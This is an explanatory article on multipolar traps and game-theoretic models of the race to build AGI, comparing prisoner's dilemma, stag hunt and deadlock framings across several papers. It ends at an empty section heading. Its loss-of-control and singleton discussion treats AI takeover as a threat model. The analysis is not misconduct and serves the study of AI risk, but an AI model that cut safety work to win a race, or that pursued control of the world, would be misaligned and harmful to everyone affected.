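# Competition as a source of AI risk, and how to tell coordination failures from other causes of harm

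## What a multipolar trap is

A multipolar trap arises when several competitors each do what is best for themselves and together produce a result that all of them dislike. None can escape alone, because whoever stops first loses ground to the rest. Writers on AI risk use the idea to explain why companies and governments might build dangerous systems faster than any of them would like. A developer that spends another six months on testing may lose customers and staff to one that does not. A state may be reluctant to hold back because it fears what a rival would do with the lead. On this view, much of the danger comes from competition itself, and better intentions at any one company would change little.

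Critics argue that people blame multipolar traps for harms that have other causes, such as a firm with too much power, a mistake, or someone who wanted the harm or did not mind it. The distinction matters because an agreement among competitors can end a trap but does little about a monopolist or a bug. Deciding whether a particular case is a trap requires a definition strict enough to exclude some cases.

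### A thousand fish farms

The standard illustration comes from *Meditations on Moloch* (2014) by the blogger Scott Alexander, who took it from his own earlier writing. The full version is in *The Non-Libertarian FAQ*, which he wrote around 2012 and reposted on Slate Star Codex in 2017.

A thousand companies each run a fish farm on the same lake, and in clean water each farm earns $1,000 a month. Each farm also produces waste that lowers the earnings of every farm on the lake, including its own, by $1 a month. When all thousand pollute, each loses $1,000 a month and makes nothing. Then somebody invents a filter that removes a farm's waste and costs $300 a month to run. All the farms install it, the water clears, and each makes $700 a month.

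One owner, Steve, gets tired of paying and switches his filter off. He saves $300 and his own waste costs him $1, so he earns $999 while everyone else earns $699. His neighbours see this and start switching off their filters too. If *k* farms run without filters, a farm without one earns 1,000 − *k* dollars and a farm with one earns 700 − *k*.

| Farms without a filter | Profit with a filter | Profit without one |
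|---|---|---|
| 0 | $700 | – |
| 1 | $699 | $999 |
| 300 | $400 | $700 |
| 400 | $300 | $600 |
| 999 | −$299 | $1 |
| 1,000 | – | $0 |

Steve's gain lasts only until 300 farms have stopped filtering, when he is back to the $700 a month he started with. After that, he earns less than he would if everyone had kept filtering. Yet no matter how polluted the lake is, an owner who still runs a filter gains $299 a month by switching it off, because he saves $300 and his own waste does only $1 of damage to his fish. His decision also costs the other 999 farms $1 each, so the farms together lose a net $700 a month for every filter switched off.

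In game theory, a Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party can gain by changing only its own. Leaving all thousand filters off is a Nash equilibrium, because an owner who turned his filter back on would pay $300 a month to spare himself $1 of damage, a net loss of $299. Running all thousand is not, because any owner could gain $299 a month by turning his off. The dead lake is also a coordination failure, which is an outcome that all the parties rank below another they could reach by changing together, and that lasts because none gains by changing alone.

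Steve eventually proposes a pact. Everyone signs except Mike, who then earns $999 while the others earn $699, and the pact unravels the way the first arrangement did. Pacts can work slightly better than the story suggests. If *m* farms filter while the rest pollute, each of the *m* earns *m* − 300 dollars, so any group of more than 300 does better than it would on the dead lake, even with free riders. But each member would earn still more by leaving. In the story, the most profitable solution is for Steve to declare himself King of the Lake and threaten anyone who does not filter, and a fine of $300 a month would be enough.

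These figures describe only a coordination failure, because Steve has not taken customers from anyone. A multipolar trap is a coordination failure that competition keeps in place, in which those who give up some shared value gain an advantage over those who keep it. The lake would become a multipolar trap if the farms competed in the same market. With $300 a month more than his neighbours, Steve could then cut his prices, survive a bad season or buy the farm next door, and an owner who filters out of conscience might be out of business in five years.

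In Alexander's account, a multipolar trap arises when competitors all pursuing some goal X find that they can get more of it if they "throw some other value under the bus". Those willing to do so flourish, while the rest disappear. In the end, everyone's relative position is about the same as before, but everyone is worse off in absolute terms. This can happen without anyone choosing it. One of his examples is an island where the rat population grows until food runs short. A sect that gives up making art to spend more time foraging loses slightly fewer of its young in each generation, and after enough generations no rat makes art.

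Slate Star Codex gives the collapse of the northern cod fishery off Canada as a real example. In its account, fishermen worried about the warnings, but none wanted to catch less when competitors would catch the fish they left. Part of the collapse was due to error, though. Canada had set catch limits for years beforehand, but they were too high because its scientists overestimated how many fish remained.

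### Three games

The conditions needed for a pact to hold depend on how the parties rank four outcomes. By convention, R is what a party gets when everyone holds back, T is what it gets by defecting while the others hold back, P is what it gets when everyone defects, and S is what it gets by holding back alone. Small changes to the numbers in the lake example produce three different games. Each table below shows one farm's monthly profit, and the same table applies to every other farm.

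The lake, as Alexander describes it, is a **prisoner's dilemma** (T > R > P > S). Each side does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both prefer mutual restraint to mutual defection.

| | The others filter | The others pollute |
|---|---|---|
| This farm filters | R = $700 | S = −$299 |
| This farm pollutes | T = $999 | P = $0 |

The prisoner's dilemma gets its name from a story about two prisoners, each of whom gets a lighter sentence by informing on the other. A guest on the podcast Clearer Thinking described the two-person version, played once, as the simplest form of a multipolar trap, and said the trap usually involves many players.

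Now suppose a supermarket chain pays every farm an extra $400 a month as long as the whole lake stays clean. A single polluter ends the bonus for everyone. The farms are then in a **stag hunt**, where R > T ≥ P > S. The name refers to hunters who must work together to catch a stag, while each can catch a hare alone.

| | The others filter | The others pollute |
|---|---|---|
| This farm filters | R = $1,100 | S = −$299 |
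| This farm pollutes | T = $999 | P = $0 |

An owner who expects the others to filter now wants to filter too, so the clean lake is a Nash equilibrium. The dead lake is still an equilibrium, and which one the owners reach depends on whether they trust each other to filter.

The third game has no supermarket, and each farm's waste costs every farm 20 cents instead of $1. If every farm pollutes, each loses $200, which is less than the price of the filter. This is **deadlock** (T > P > R > S), in which the players prefer mutual defection to mutual restraint.

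| | The others filter | The others pollute |
|---|---|---|
| This farm filters | R = $700 | S = $500.20 |
| This farm pollutes | T = $999.80 | P = $800 |

The water is dirty and every owner would vote to leave it that way. There is no trap here to escape.

Players in a stag hunt need assurance that the others will cooperate. An owner who believes the rest will filter doesn't have to be forced to, so inspections, public promises, or a pledge that binds only when everyone has signed it may be enough. In *Soooo.... why doesn't someone build an app for this??*, a contributor to the forum LessWrong wanted software for roughly this kind of problem, where people can't rationally act unless they expect others to, but can once enough of them agree. The funding site Kickstarter already does this for projects that lack only money.

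Assurance can still be hard to get. Under the supermarket's terms, an owner gains $101 by filtering if all 999 others filter too, but loses $299 if even one does not. He should therefore filter only if he thinks there is at least about a 75% chance that all of them will. If the owners decide independently, he needs to be well over 99.9% confident in each of them. With only two owners, he would need to be about 75% confident in the other.

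Trust doesn't solve a prisoner's dilemma, because an owner who is certain that the others will filter still gains the same $299 by cheating. Something has to change the payoffs, and enforcement is one way to do it. Alexander reduces government to two ingredients, agreements and a mechanism for enforcing them. Many other groups also have both, such as students who shun cheats. But enforcers have incentives too. Alexander points out that governments fall into traps themselves, and that an all-powerful ruler who answered to nobody would escape those traps only by subjecting everyone to one person's whims.

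The other way is repetition. Suppose the owners all switch off for good as soon as anyone cheats. A cheat then collects $999 for one month and nothing afterwards, while an honest owner collects $700 every month. Honesty is more profitable if the owner values a dollar next month at no less than (T − R)/(T − P) of a dollar today, which on the lake is 299/999, or about 30 cents. Nearly any business would value it at more than that. But the threat works only if the others notice the cheating, and Mike's waste costs each of them $1 in $700, which they could easily blame on the weather. Carrying out the threat also ruins all thousand owners, 999 of whom did nothing wrong. Repetition is much more likely to work between two rivals who watch each other closely than among a thousand who don't.

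Some cases change from one type of game to another as the numbers change. Slate Star Codex imagines a firm, Wanda's Widgets, with a million customers who each spend $100 a year. The firm does something that offends all of them and brings in an extra $10 million. The nearest rival charges $150. A boycott by about 100,000 people would make the practice unprofitable, but a customer who expects far fewer to join would pay an extra $50 for nothing, and one who expects more than enough can let the others boycott. Only someone who thinks the boycott is exactly one person short has a selfish reason to join. Telling customers that support is strong, which would solve a stag hunt, could reduce participation here.

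### The conditions for a trap

Four conditions follow from the definition, and a case has to meet all of them.

1. Several parties decide independently, and none can impose its will on the rest.
2. They could reach, by acting together, an alternative that every one of them prefers.
3. A party that changes its conduct alone loses by it.
4. Competition punishes restraint: those who hold back lose ground to those who do not.

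Deadlock fails the second condition, which is also the easiest to assume without checking, because onlookers who dislike an outcome tend to suppose that the people producing it dislike it too. The condition can also fail for just one participant. If a farm sits upstream, where nobody else's waste reaches it, its owner has no reason to want a pact and is outside the trap, even though the other 999 owners are in it.

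The third condition has to count everything a party cares about, not only money. An owner who would pay $300 a month just to keep the water clean loses nothing by being the only one to filter. Some of the disputes over the essay's examples start from this point. Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, for instance, objects that the essay appears to assume wholly selfish behaviour.

A stag hunt that has settled on mutual defection can meet all four conditions, provided that the parties compete and any party that holds back alone falls behind. It is the more hopeful kind of trap, since the parties may escape it simply by becoming confident that the others will cooperate.

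The fourth condition excludes an example that Alexander treats as a trap. He imagines a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and join in killing anyone who disobeys or fails to enforce the rules. All the citizens hate this, and none can safely stop. But no citizen gets ahead of another by taking more shocks. The citizens comply because they fear punishment, so this is a coordination failure but not a multipolar trap, and a remedy aimed at competition would not fix it.

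Competitive pressure varies in strength. In the fiercest contests, Alexander argues, everyone who keeps a value that puts them at a disadvantage disappears. In milder ones, people merely fail to make improvements they all know how to make. Scientific journals, for example, avoid being the first to publish negative results because they would look dull beside their rivals. He also lists four things that hold this process back. Competitors with spare resources can keep a value despite the disadvantage; a rich fish farmer, for example, can run his filter at a loss for decades. There are physical limits on how far anyone can cut. Firms and politicians have to please customers, workers and voters to win. And people sometimes manage to coordinate. Whether competition rules out restraint therefore depends on how much a party would lose by it and whether it could bear the loss, as well as on whether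 it has competitors.

### Traps and externalities

An externality is a cost that falls on people other than the one whose action causes it. Slate Star Codex gives the example of a man who sells his house to a careless wasp farmer. Both are happy with the sale, but the wasps sting the neighbours.

The lake also has externalities, because each owner's waste costs each of the other 999 a dollar. It is a trap because the owners who impose these costs also bear them. Suppose instead that a river carries all the waste down to a village. Each farm now earns $1,000 a month without a filter and $700 with one, whatever its neighbours do. The farms may be fierce rivals, and the villagers may lose far more than the $300,000 a month that filters would cost, but the farmers are not trapped, because they profit at the villagers' expense. They would vote down a rule that made them all filter, and a King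 of the Lake who cared only about farmers' profits would never issue one. The villagers need a regulator, a court, or enough money to pay the farms to stop polluting.

For identical competitors, the boundary can be calculated. Suppose there are *n* farms, a filter costs *c*, and each farm's waste costs every farm *d*. If *c* is less than *d*, each owner filters for his own sake. If *c* is more than *nd*, the owners as a group are better off polluting, and any harm to outsiders is a plain externality. The dilemma exists only when *d* < *c* < *nd*. With the original figures, that is 1 < 300 < 1,000. If *d* drops to 20 cents, *nd* falls to 200 and the dilemma disappears, though the farms release just as much waste as before.

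In many real cases, some of the harm will fall on the competitors and the rest on outsiders. Whether the competitors are trapped depends on their own share. If it is smaller than what they gain by carrying on, they have no reason to want a pact, however badly everyone else fares. A useful test of any supposed trap is therefore whether the competitors would welcome a rule that bound them all equally.

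### Where the words come from

The "multipolar" half of the phrase has its background in the work of the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) contrasts a "multipolar world where opposing agencies have significant powers" with a singleton, a world order with "a single decision-making agency at the highest level" that can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the main features of its domain. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that everybody follows and enforces. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) has a chapter on multipolar scenarios, which the reading-group summary *Superintelligence 17* describes as situations where no single agent takes over the world.

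Bostrom was interested in singletons because they could solve problems, such as arms races, that a world of many independent powers may be unable to solve. He did not simply advocate for them, because a singleton that goes bad takes the whole civilization with it, whereas a badly run state among many may lose people to its neighbours, copy them, or be conquered by them. A multipolar trap requires several centres of power, but having them also protects against other disasters.

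"Moloch" is a nickname for a multipolar trap. Alexander took it from Allen Ginsberg's poem *Howl*, where the god of child sacrifice stands for whatever fills a potentially fair world with prisons and smokestacks. Alexander said explicitly that no such agent exists. He personified the system to show how little it resembles a person, since it can produce results that nobody in it wants.

Here, multipolar means having several independent centres of power or decision-making, none of which can impose its will on the rest. These centres may be companies, such as developers in the same market. Companies usually have a government above them that could make them all cooperate, so a trap among companies in one country lasts only while that government is unable or unwilling to act. States have no such authority above them and have to rely on treaties that they enforce themselves.

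Applied to AI systems, "multipolar" describes a possible future more than the present. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) contrasts a future in which one artificial general intelligence controls everything with one in which many AIs compete and cooperate. Counting the AI systems in a world is not enough to tell which future it resembles, because, as Bostrom noted, a singleton may contain a great variety of agents pursuing their own goals. A million copies of a model make a single pole as long as one company controls them all.

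## Whether the AI race is a trap

People who call the AI race a trap usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China. Each wants to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can substitute for human thinking in nearly all economic and military work. Losing would be much worse for either country than a tie in which neither builds it, and neither can verify that the other is holding back. So both race, although both would prefer that neither did.

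Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued along these lines in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expected superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, to bring such a decisive economic and military advantage that a country a few months behind might never catch up. He thought a treaty would be unstable because "breakout" is too easy. Either side could rush to build superintelligence, and fear that the other was about to do so would be reason enough to go first. He added that governments alarmed enough to want a treaty would also understand what they stood to gain by winning.

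*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), written for RAND, an American research organisation, turns the argument into a small model with two countries. Each chooses a baseline pace or an accelerated one that neglects safety, and one of them is certain to build AGI whatever they choose. The first to build it gets *A* and the other gets *B*. If either country accelerates, both also lose *c* because of the added danger. If they choose the same pace, they are equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of being first is *x*, which is less than one half.

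A country that accelerates alone therefore gains (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) and loses *c*. Suppose that coming first is worth 100, coming second is worth 20, and *x* is 25%. The gain is then 20. If *c* is below 20, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If *c* is above 20, each country does best to keep to the baseline if its rival does, and the game is a stag hunt. The report's title describes only the prisoner's dilemma. Abraham and colleagues say the United States and China are in one if both judge that the benefits of coming first outweigh the risks.

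They also let the countries choose again in every round until AGI arrives. Each can threaten to rush permanently if the other rushes, much as the fish farmers could threaten to switch off their filters. The threat can keep both countries going slowly while AGI is still unlikely to arrive in any one round, provided that they do better in the meantime when both go slowly than when both rush. The threat weakens as AGI gets closer, because the game ends when somebody builds it.

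### How much danger it takes

Defenders of the race often say that restraint makes sense only if the danger is enormous. The writer Hunter Ash rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons because a country can build a bomb without firing it, and can fire it later in retaliation. With AGI, in Ash's view, building and firing are the same act, so a country that holds back has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is well above 50%.

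*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a post from August 2026 by a philosophy teacher, replies to Ash with a model in which restraint means not building at all. Let *W* be the value of winning the race with an AI that stays under control, and let losing to a rival's controlled AI cost the same amount, *W*. If the winner loses control, both sides suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them *D*. The probability of that, if anyone builds, is *p*. The four outcomes are then worth the following to each side:

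- If neither builds, nothing happens, and each gets 0.
- A side that builds alone gets (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.
- A side that holds back while its rival builds gets −(1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*.
- If both build, each has an even chance of winning, so the gains and losses from the contest cancel and each expects −*pD*.

If the rival builds, building is always better, by (1 − *p*)*W*. If the rival holds back, building is better only when (1 − *p*)*W* is more than *pD*, that is, when *p* is less than *W*/(*W* + *D*). The race is a prisoner's dilemma if *p* is below that threshold and a stag hunt if *p* is above it. Ash's figure of 50% is right if *D* equals *W*, so that losing control of the AI is no worse than losing to the other country. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold falls to 10%. The table gives the payoffs for that case, in units of *W*, with *p* below and above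 10%.

| Outcome for one side | *p* = 5% | *p* = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Neither builds | 0 | 0 |
| It builds alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both build | −0.45 | −1.80 |
| Only its rival builds | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5%, a side that trusts its rival completely still gains by building. At 20%, it would be hurting itself.

Mutual racing is still an equilibrium when *p* is 20%, though, because a side that expects its rival to build loses 1.80 by building too and 2.60 by holding back. Holding back is the better bet only if the chance that the rival will also hold back is more than (1 − *p*)*W*/*pD*, which is 44% when *p* is 20% and 81% when *p* is 12%. Agreement therefore doesn't suddenly become easy at 10%, where the game's classification changes, because just above that threshold each side would have to be almost certain that the other would hold back.

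Either way, the race can meet the conditions for a multipolar trap. In both columns, the two sides prefer mutual restraint to mutual racing, and neither can stop alone without falling behind. The post disputes the belief that only enforcement could get them out of the trap.

That changes if the winner gains more than the loser loses. Two evenly matched rivals then expect to gain from the contest, and when the risk is low enough they prefer racing to a mutual halt, which makes the game a deadlock. If the loser loses only half of *W*, with *D* still at 9*W*, both sides would choose to race whenever the risk *p* is below about 2.7%, and would reject even a perfectly enforceable treaty to halt. The 10% threshold does not change, because it depends only on what a side gains by building alone.

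One side can also be in deadlock even when the other is not. If losing means a loss of the full *W*, a country with a 70% chance of winning prefers the race at any *p* below about 4.3%. Like the farmer upstream, it then has no reason to agree to a pact.

Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts had made a less formal version of the case for years. Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, observed that people who fear a machine that could annihilate humanity often respond by trying to build a safer one sooner, when they could also try to prevent such machines from being built. Her 2023 article in Time disputes the arms-race analogy, in which a careful lab must sprint because a reckless one will otherwise win. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, accepts that AI companies are going fast and that they call it a race, but argues that going fast is "not clearly good,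 even selfishly". Katzke and Futerman (2025) likewise call the contest between states a trust dilemma. They argue that the beliefs that make a state want to race, above all the belief that superintelligence would decide any war, also imply that racing raises the risk of war and of losing control of the AI.

### When a worse catastrophe does not deter

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches a seemingly opposite conclusion, that making the shared catastrophe worse does not slow the race. In the winner-takes-all version of the model, the first player to deploy AGI invests *I* and collects a prize *V* if the system is safe, while the other player gets nothing. If the system is unsafe, which again has probability *p*, both lose *D*. The leader therefore expects (1 − *p*)*V* − *pD* − *I*, and the follower expects −*pD*.

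The term *pD* appears in the payoffs for both leading and following, so it cancels when a player compares them. Leading is better than following when *V* exceeds *I*/(1 − *p*), regardless of *D*. But the leader expects a net gain only if *V* exceeds (*I* + *pD*)/(1 − *p*). Tan calls the range between these thresholds the "suicide region", where players deploy despite expecting a net loss. With *I* at 1 and *p* at 20%, the lower threshold is 1.25. The upper one is 3.5 when *D* is 9 and 23.75 when *D* is 90. Making the catastrophe ten times as bad therefore makes the region ten times as wide without changing the threshold at which players deploy.

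The two models conflict less than they seem to. Tan's player cannot choose a world in which nobody deploys. If the player waits, the rival deploys, and the rival's system is just as likely to end in ruin. The August post includes the option that nobody deploys, and *D* matters there because mutual restraint avoids the catastrophe altogether. Once a rival is certain to build, *D* cancels out in the post's model too, and so does *c* in RAND's.

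Apart from the investment cost, Tan's upper threshold is the same as the post's, since *V* > *pD*/(1 − *p*) can be rewritten as *p* < *V*/(*V* + *D*). The suicide region is therefore roughly the stag hunt's range, but with players who no longer expect each other to stop. A larger *D* widens this range in both models. In Tan's model, that means more situations in which rivals race towards ruin, while in the post's it means more situations in which they could agree to stop and have no reason to cheat.

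Tan explains the difference from RAND's result in similar terms. Abraham and colleagues model a choice made before the race begins, whereas in Tan's model the race is under way and the opponent accelerates by default. This is an assumption, and the model does not show that it holds for Washington and Beijing. A plain-language version published by the Lowy Institute asserts that it does: both capitals understand that the technology is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first.

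The choice of model affects what to expect from a "warning shot", a serious AI accident that falls short of catastrophe. In the post's model, an accident that raised both sides' estimates of *p* or *D* could turn a prisoner's dilemma into a stag hunt. Tan expects such an accident to change little unless it leads governments to change the payoffs. Tan's proposals include making developers post a bond that they forfeit if they deploy without a safety certificate, and sharing the prize. With the figures above and *D* at 9, the follower would have to receive about 39% of the prize before the players waited as long as a planner who cared about both would want.

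A warning shot could speed up the race. If a player thinks its own system is safer than its rival's, leading brings an extra benefit of *D* times the difference in risk, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". With *D* at 9*W*, a gap of ten percentage points is worth 0.9*W*, nearly as much as the prize. Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, who run Anthropic, xAI and OpenAI, though they cannot all be right about being the safest. In the post's model, a side that puts its own risk at 20% and its rival's at 30% needs 55% confidence in the rival before it will hold back, up from 44%.

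### A moratorium out of self-interest

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be built safely. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, objected that a unilateral moratorium would give China an enormous advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) addresses the stronger objection that even a mutual moratorium would fail because each state would gain by breaking it. *The Selfish Moratorium*, a summary from the same group at KU Leuven, traces this objection to a hidden assumption about how bad it would be to lose control.

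In their model, a state that races is more likely to win but runs a 15% risk of catastrophe. They base that figure on surveys of AI researchers, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance of a disaster on that scale. A state that pauses is slower, but it can still win, and if it does its system is certain to be safe. For two equally capable states in a winner-takes-all contest, with little uncertainty about the technology, their formulas give two thresholds:

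| Cost of catastrophe, as a multiple of a safe win | What the states do | Name in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Below about 1.6 | Both race | Preemption |
| 1.6 to 8.9 | Each does what it expects the other to do | Trust |
| Above 8.9 | Both pause, whatever the other does | Safe Harmony |

The middle band is a stag hunt. If the technology is twice as uncertain, the thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because neither state can count on winning the race by sprinting.

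The fourth possibility, Subversion, appears when one state is well ahead. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both states follow the same policy, it will pause once catastrophe is about 1.4 times as bad as a safe win is good, even if its rival races. The laggard will keep racing until catastrophe is about 3.6 times as bad, because cutting corners is its best chance of catching up. Between those two thresholds, the laggard would race even if the leader paused.

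Safe Harmony depends heavily on how the model treats a pause. A state that pauses while an equal rival races still has an 18% chance of winning, and if it wins, it removes the danger completely. In the August post, a state that holds back can never win, so it always prefers to build once its rival does. A halt enforced by treaty looks more like the post's version. States are therefore less likely to stop without trusting each other than the upper threshold suggests, although the case for the middle band doesn't rely on their doing so.

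Roussel and colleagues believe that states are coming to see a loss of control as a worse outcome than they used to. They cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park and the government safety institutes that followed. This evidence, mostly from 2023 and 2024, shows that people were worried, but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against defeat, which their thresholds depend on. They concede that the room for a moratorium currently appears limited.

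### What winning would be worth

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) dispute the payoffs themselves. They start by presenting the racers' view as a prisoner's dilemma in which each side gets 3 points if both hold back and 2 if both race. If only one side races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. They then revise this model in two steps.

They first cut the value of a mutual race from 2 to 1. Racing leaves less time for safety research at every level of capability, and evaluations that detect danger are of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping. Even a well-controlled AGI would not remove the risk that somebody misuses it or that a frightened rival starts a preventive war.

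Their second revision lowers the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, because the first country to build AGI may not be able to dominate the rest. If progress is gradual, a small lead might not be decisive, and large leads are hard to keep. Spies could steal the model, since leading AI companies reach only about the second or third of five recognised levels of security. A country that feared imminent defeat could sabotage or bomb the data centres.

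Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum say that racing is no longer the dominant strategy on the revised figures. That is true only in the strict sense, because racing still never earns less than restraint. Both earn 3 against a rival that holds back, while racing earns 1 and restraint 0 against a rival that races. A cautious government would therefore still race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum need another reason for a government to prefer restraint when its rival holds back, and they look for it in the further benefits of cooperation, such as joint work on safety and on preventing misuse.

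The first revision may matter more than they claim. The August post gives *p* the same value whether one side builds or two. Suppose instead that a lone builder runs a 20% risk and that competition raises that risk. With *D* at 9*W*, once the risk in a two-sided race exceeds about 29%, a country does better to stay out even if its rival is certain to build. Staying out is then the best choice whatever its rival does, and a government that races has miscalculated. How much competition raises the risk cannot be determined from these payoff tables.

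Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also denied, in July 2025, that a race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and developers were publishing many of their leading models. They argued that declaring a race could therefore start one. By contrast, in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* (June 2026), Niall Ferguson, a historian at the Hoover Institution, described two barely controlled races, one among a handful of companies and one between the two superpowers, and little sign of an arms control agreement.

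RAND published another analysis that month, *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), which is less hopeful. It begins with a prisoner's dilemma in which the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better to sabotage the other. Adding "wonder weapons", repeated play or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the rivalry worse. Repeated play often helps cooperation in game theory, so this result is a reason not to rely on it here. Root finds an opening for cooperation only after adding existential and systemic risks that accumulate, such as misuse and the spread of dangerous systems.

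### Beliefs and verification

In all these models, the diagnosis depends on what the parties themselves believe about *p*, *W* and *D*. Even if outsiders are certain that the risk is 20%, if the leaders on both sides put it at 2%, that estimate determines which game they play. Disagreement between the two sides is enough to cause a race. If one side believes the risk is 5% and the other believes it is 20%, with *D* at 9*W*, the first builds whatever the other does, and the second, expecting this, builds too.

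The August post argues that company leaders already believe the danger is great enough for a stag hunt. Amodei and Musk have given probabilities of 10% or more. Altman has said that the risk is "not zero", and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has called it "probably non-negligible". These statements give the argument little support. With *D* at 9*W*, 10% is exactly at the boundary, where a side would need complete confidence in its rival, and "not zero" is compatible with either game. *W* is just as uncertain. One commenter on the post noted that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing may see winning quickly as a matter of personal survival. The commenter also thought that if the two sides shared many values, most of the loser's values would probably survive a defeat. That would make losing less terrible and deadlock more likely.

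In a stag hunt, verification only has to give each side enough confidence that the other has stopped, but in a prisoner's dilemma it has to catch cheating early enough for the other side to respond. Suppose that a country caught building in secret loses its head start and ends up in an even race. With *p* at 5% and *D* at 9*W*, cheating is worth 0.50 if it succeeds and −0.45 if the rival catches it, so it is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection passes about 53%. At a risk of 1%, that threshold is 91%. The threat to respond is credible because a country that finds its rival building is better off building too.

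Aschenbrenner's claim that breakout is too easy is in effect a claim that detection would come too late. Tan also worries about the final stage. In Tan's view, reliable monitoring would calm the race while both sides were far from AGI, but once it showed that one side was close, the other might rush out an unsafe system in self-defence. Tan would therefore combine monitoring with guaranteeing the loser a share of the prize.

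*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes stopping much earlier. The treaty would halt dangerous advances in capability while leaving today's safe applications available. The further the permitted systems are from superintelligence, the longer anyone who cheated would need to reach it, and the more time inspectors would have to notice.

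## How rivalry between developers affects safety

A state deciding whether to enter a race chooses roughly between building and holding back, while a company already racing also decides how much staff, computing power and time to devote to safety. Rivalry can reduce that amount because safety work uses researchers and chips that could otherwise speed up development. A developer that does more of it finishes later, and the first to finish gets most of the reward. If the winner's system causes a disaster, the losers suffer too, so even a careful developer is exposed to the danger its rivals create.

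Suppose two equally matched developers are racing to build AGI. The first to build it earns 100 if the system works, but if it fails, each developer loses 100. Both do enough safety work to rule out failure, so each has an even chance of winning and expects 50. One of them then moves some researchers from safety to speed. Its chance of finishing first rises to 55%, but if it wins, its system now has a 2% chance of failing. It expects 52.8 and its rival expects 43.9. If the rival makes the same move, each again has an even chance of finishing first but expects 47, which is 3 less than at the start. Both then face the same choice about moving more researchers.

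The slide stops when the expected loss from further risk exceeds the expected gain from a better chance of winning. If the first move had raised the risk of failure to 6%, the developer would have expected 48.4 and left its researchers where they were. But this calculation covers only the developers' own losses. Counting the harm to everyone else, which is an externality, might have stopped the slide much sooner.

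The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pressure between companies. Several leading developers have voluntarily adopted common safety measures, but according to the report, there is little evidence of how well they work in the long run.

### An early model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this reasoning into a model that later work on AI races still cites. It came out as a technical report of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and the journal AI & Society published it in 2016. The model has five quantities:

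- *n* is the number of teams.
- *c* is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and *µ*.
- *s* is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
- *e* is the enmity between teams, from 0 (they don't care who wins) to 1 (a rival's success is as bad as a disaster).
- *µ* measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. When *µ* is low, a weak team can overtake a strong one by dropping its precautions.

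The team with the highest *c* − *s* builds the first AI. That team succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. Every team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − *e*, and a disaster at 0.

Suppose first that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team lowers its safety by a small amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*µ*, and winning in place of a rival is worth *se*. But the team also takes on an extra risk of *ε* in the one in *n* cases where it would have won anyway. The expected gain equals the expected loss when *s* = *µ*/(*en*). If *µ* is at least *en*, every team chooses total safety.

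With *µ* and *e* both at 1, two teams each choose a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams, each chooses 0.2 and the chance rises to 80%. A team with many rivals is unlikely to win by being careful, so it gives up little by taking more risk.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. When each team knows only its own capability, weaker teams take fewer precautions than stronger ones. When everyone's capability is public, a leader that is ahead by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. If it were any more careful, the second team would gain by dropping its own precautions to overtake it. With *e* at 1 and a lead of 0.3, the leader runs a 70% risk of disaster.

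The formulas give these chances of disaster when *µ* is 2:

| What teams know | 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 2 teams, *e* = 0.2 | 5 teams, *e* = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% | 12% | 10% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 10% | 22% |

In this model, risk is always lowest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. With two teams, knowing every team's capability is more dangerous than knowing only one's own when enmity (*e*) is 1, but slightly safer when *e* is 0.2. More teams usually mean more danger. The exception, shown in the third and fourth columns, occurs when teams know only their own capability and enmity is low. Only weak teams then take safety risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak with five teams than with two.

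Enmity makes the largest difference in the table. At *e* = 1, losing the race is as bad for a team as a disaster, which is an extreme assumption. If losing is as bad as winning is good, and a disaster is nine times as bad as losing, *e* is 0.2. The danger is then far smaller, and in the first row it disappears. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend building trust, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims.

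The model's teams choose once and cannot react to one another afterwards. Each team's capability is also fixed, so the model leaves out how a company divides its resources between safety and speed.

### How many firms, and with how much money

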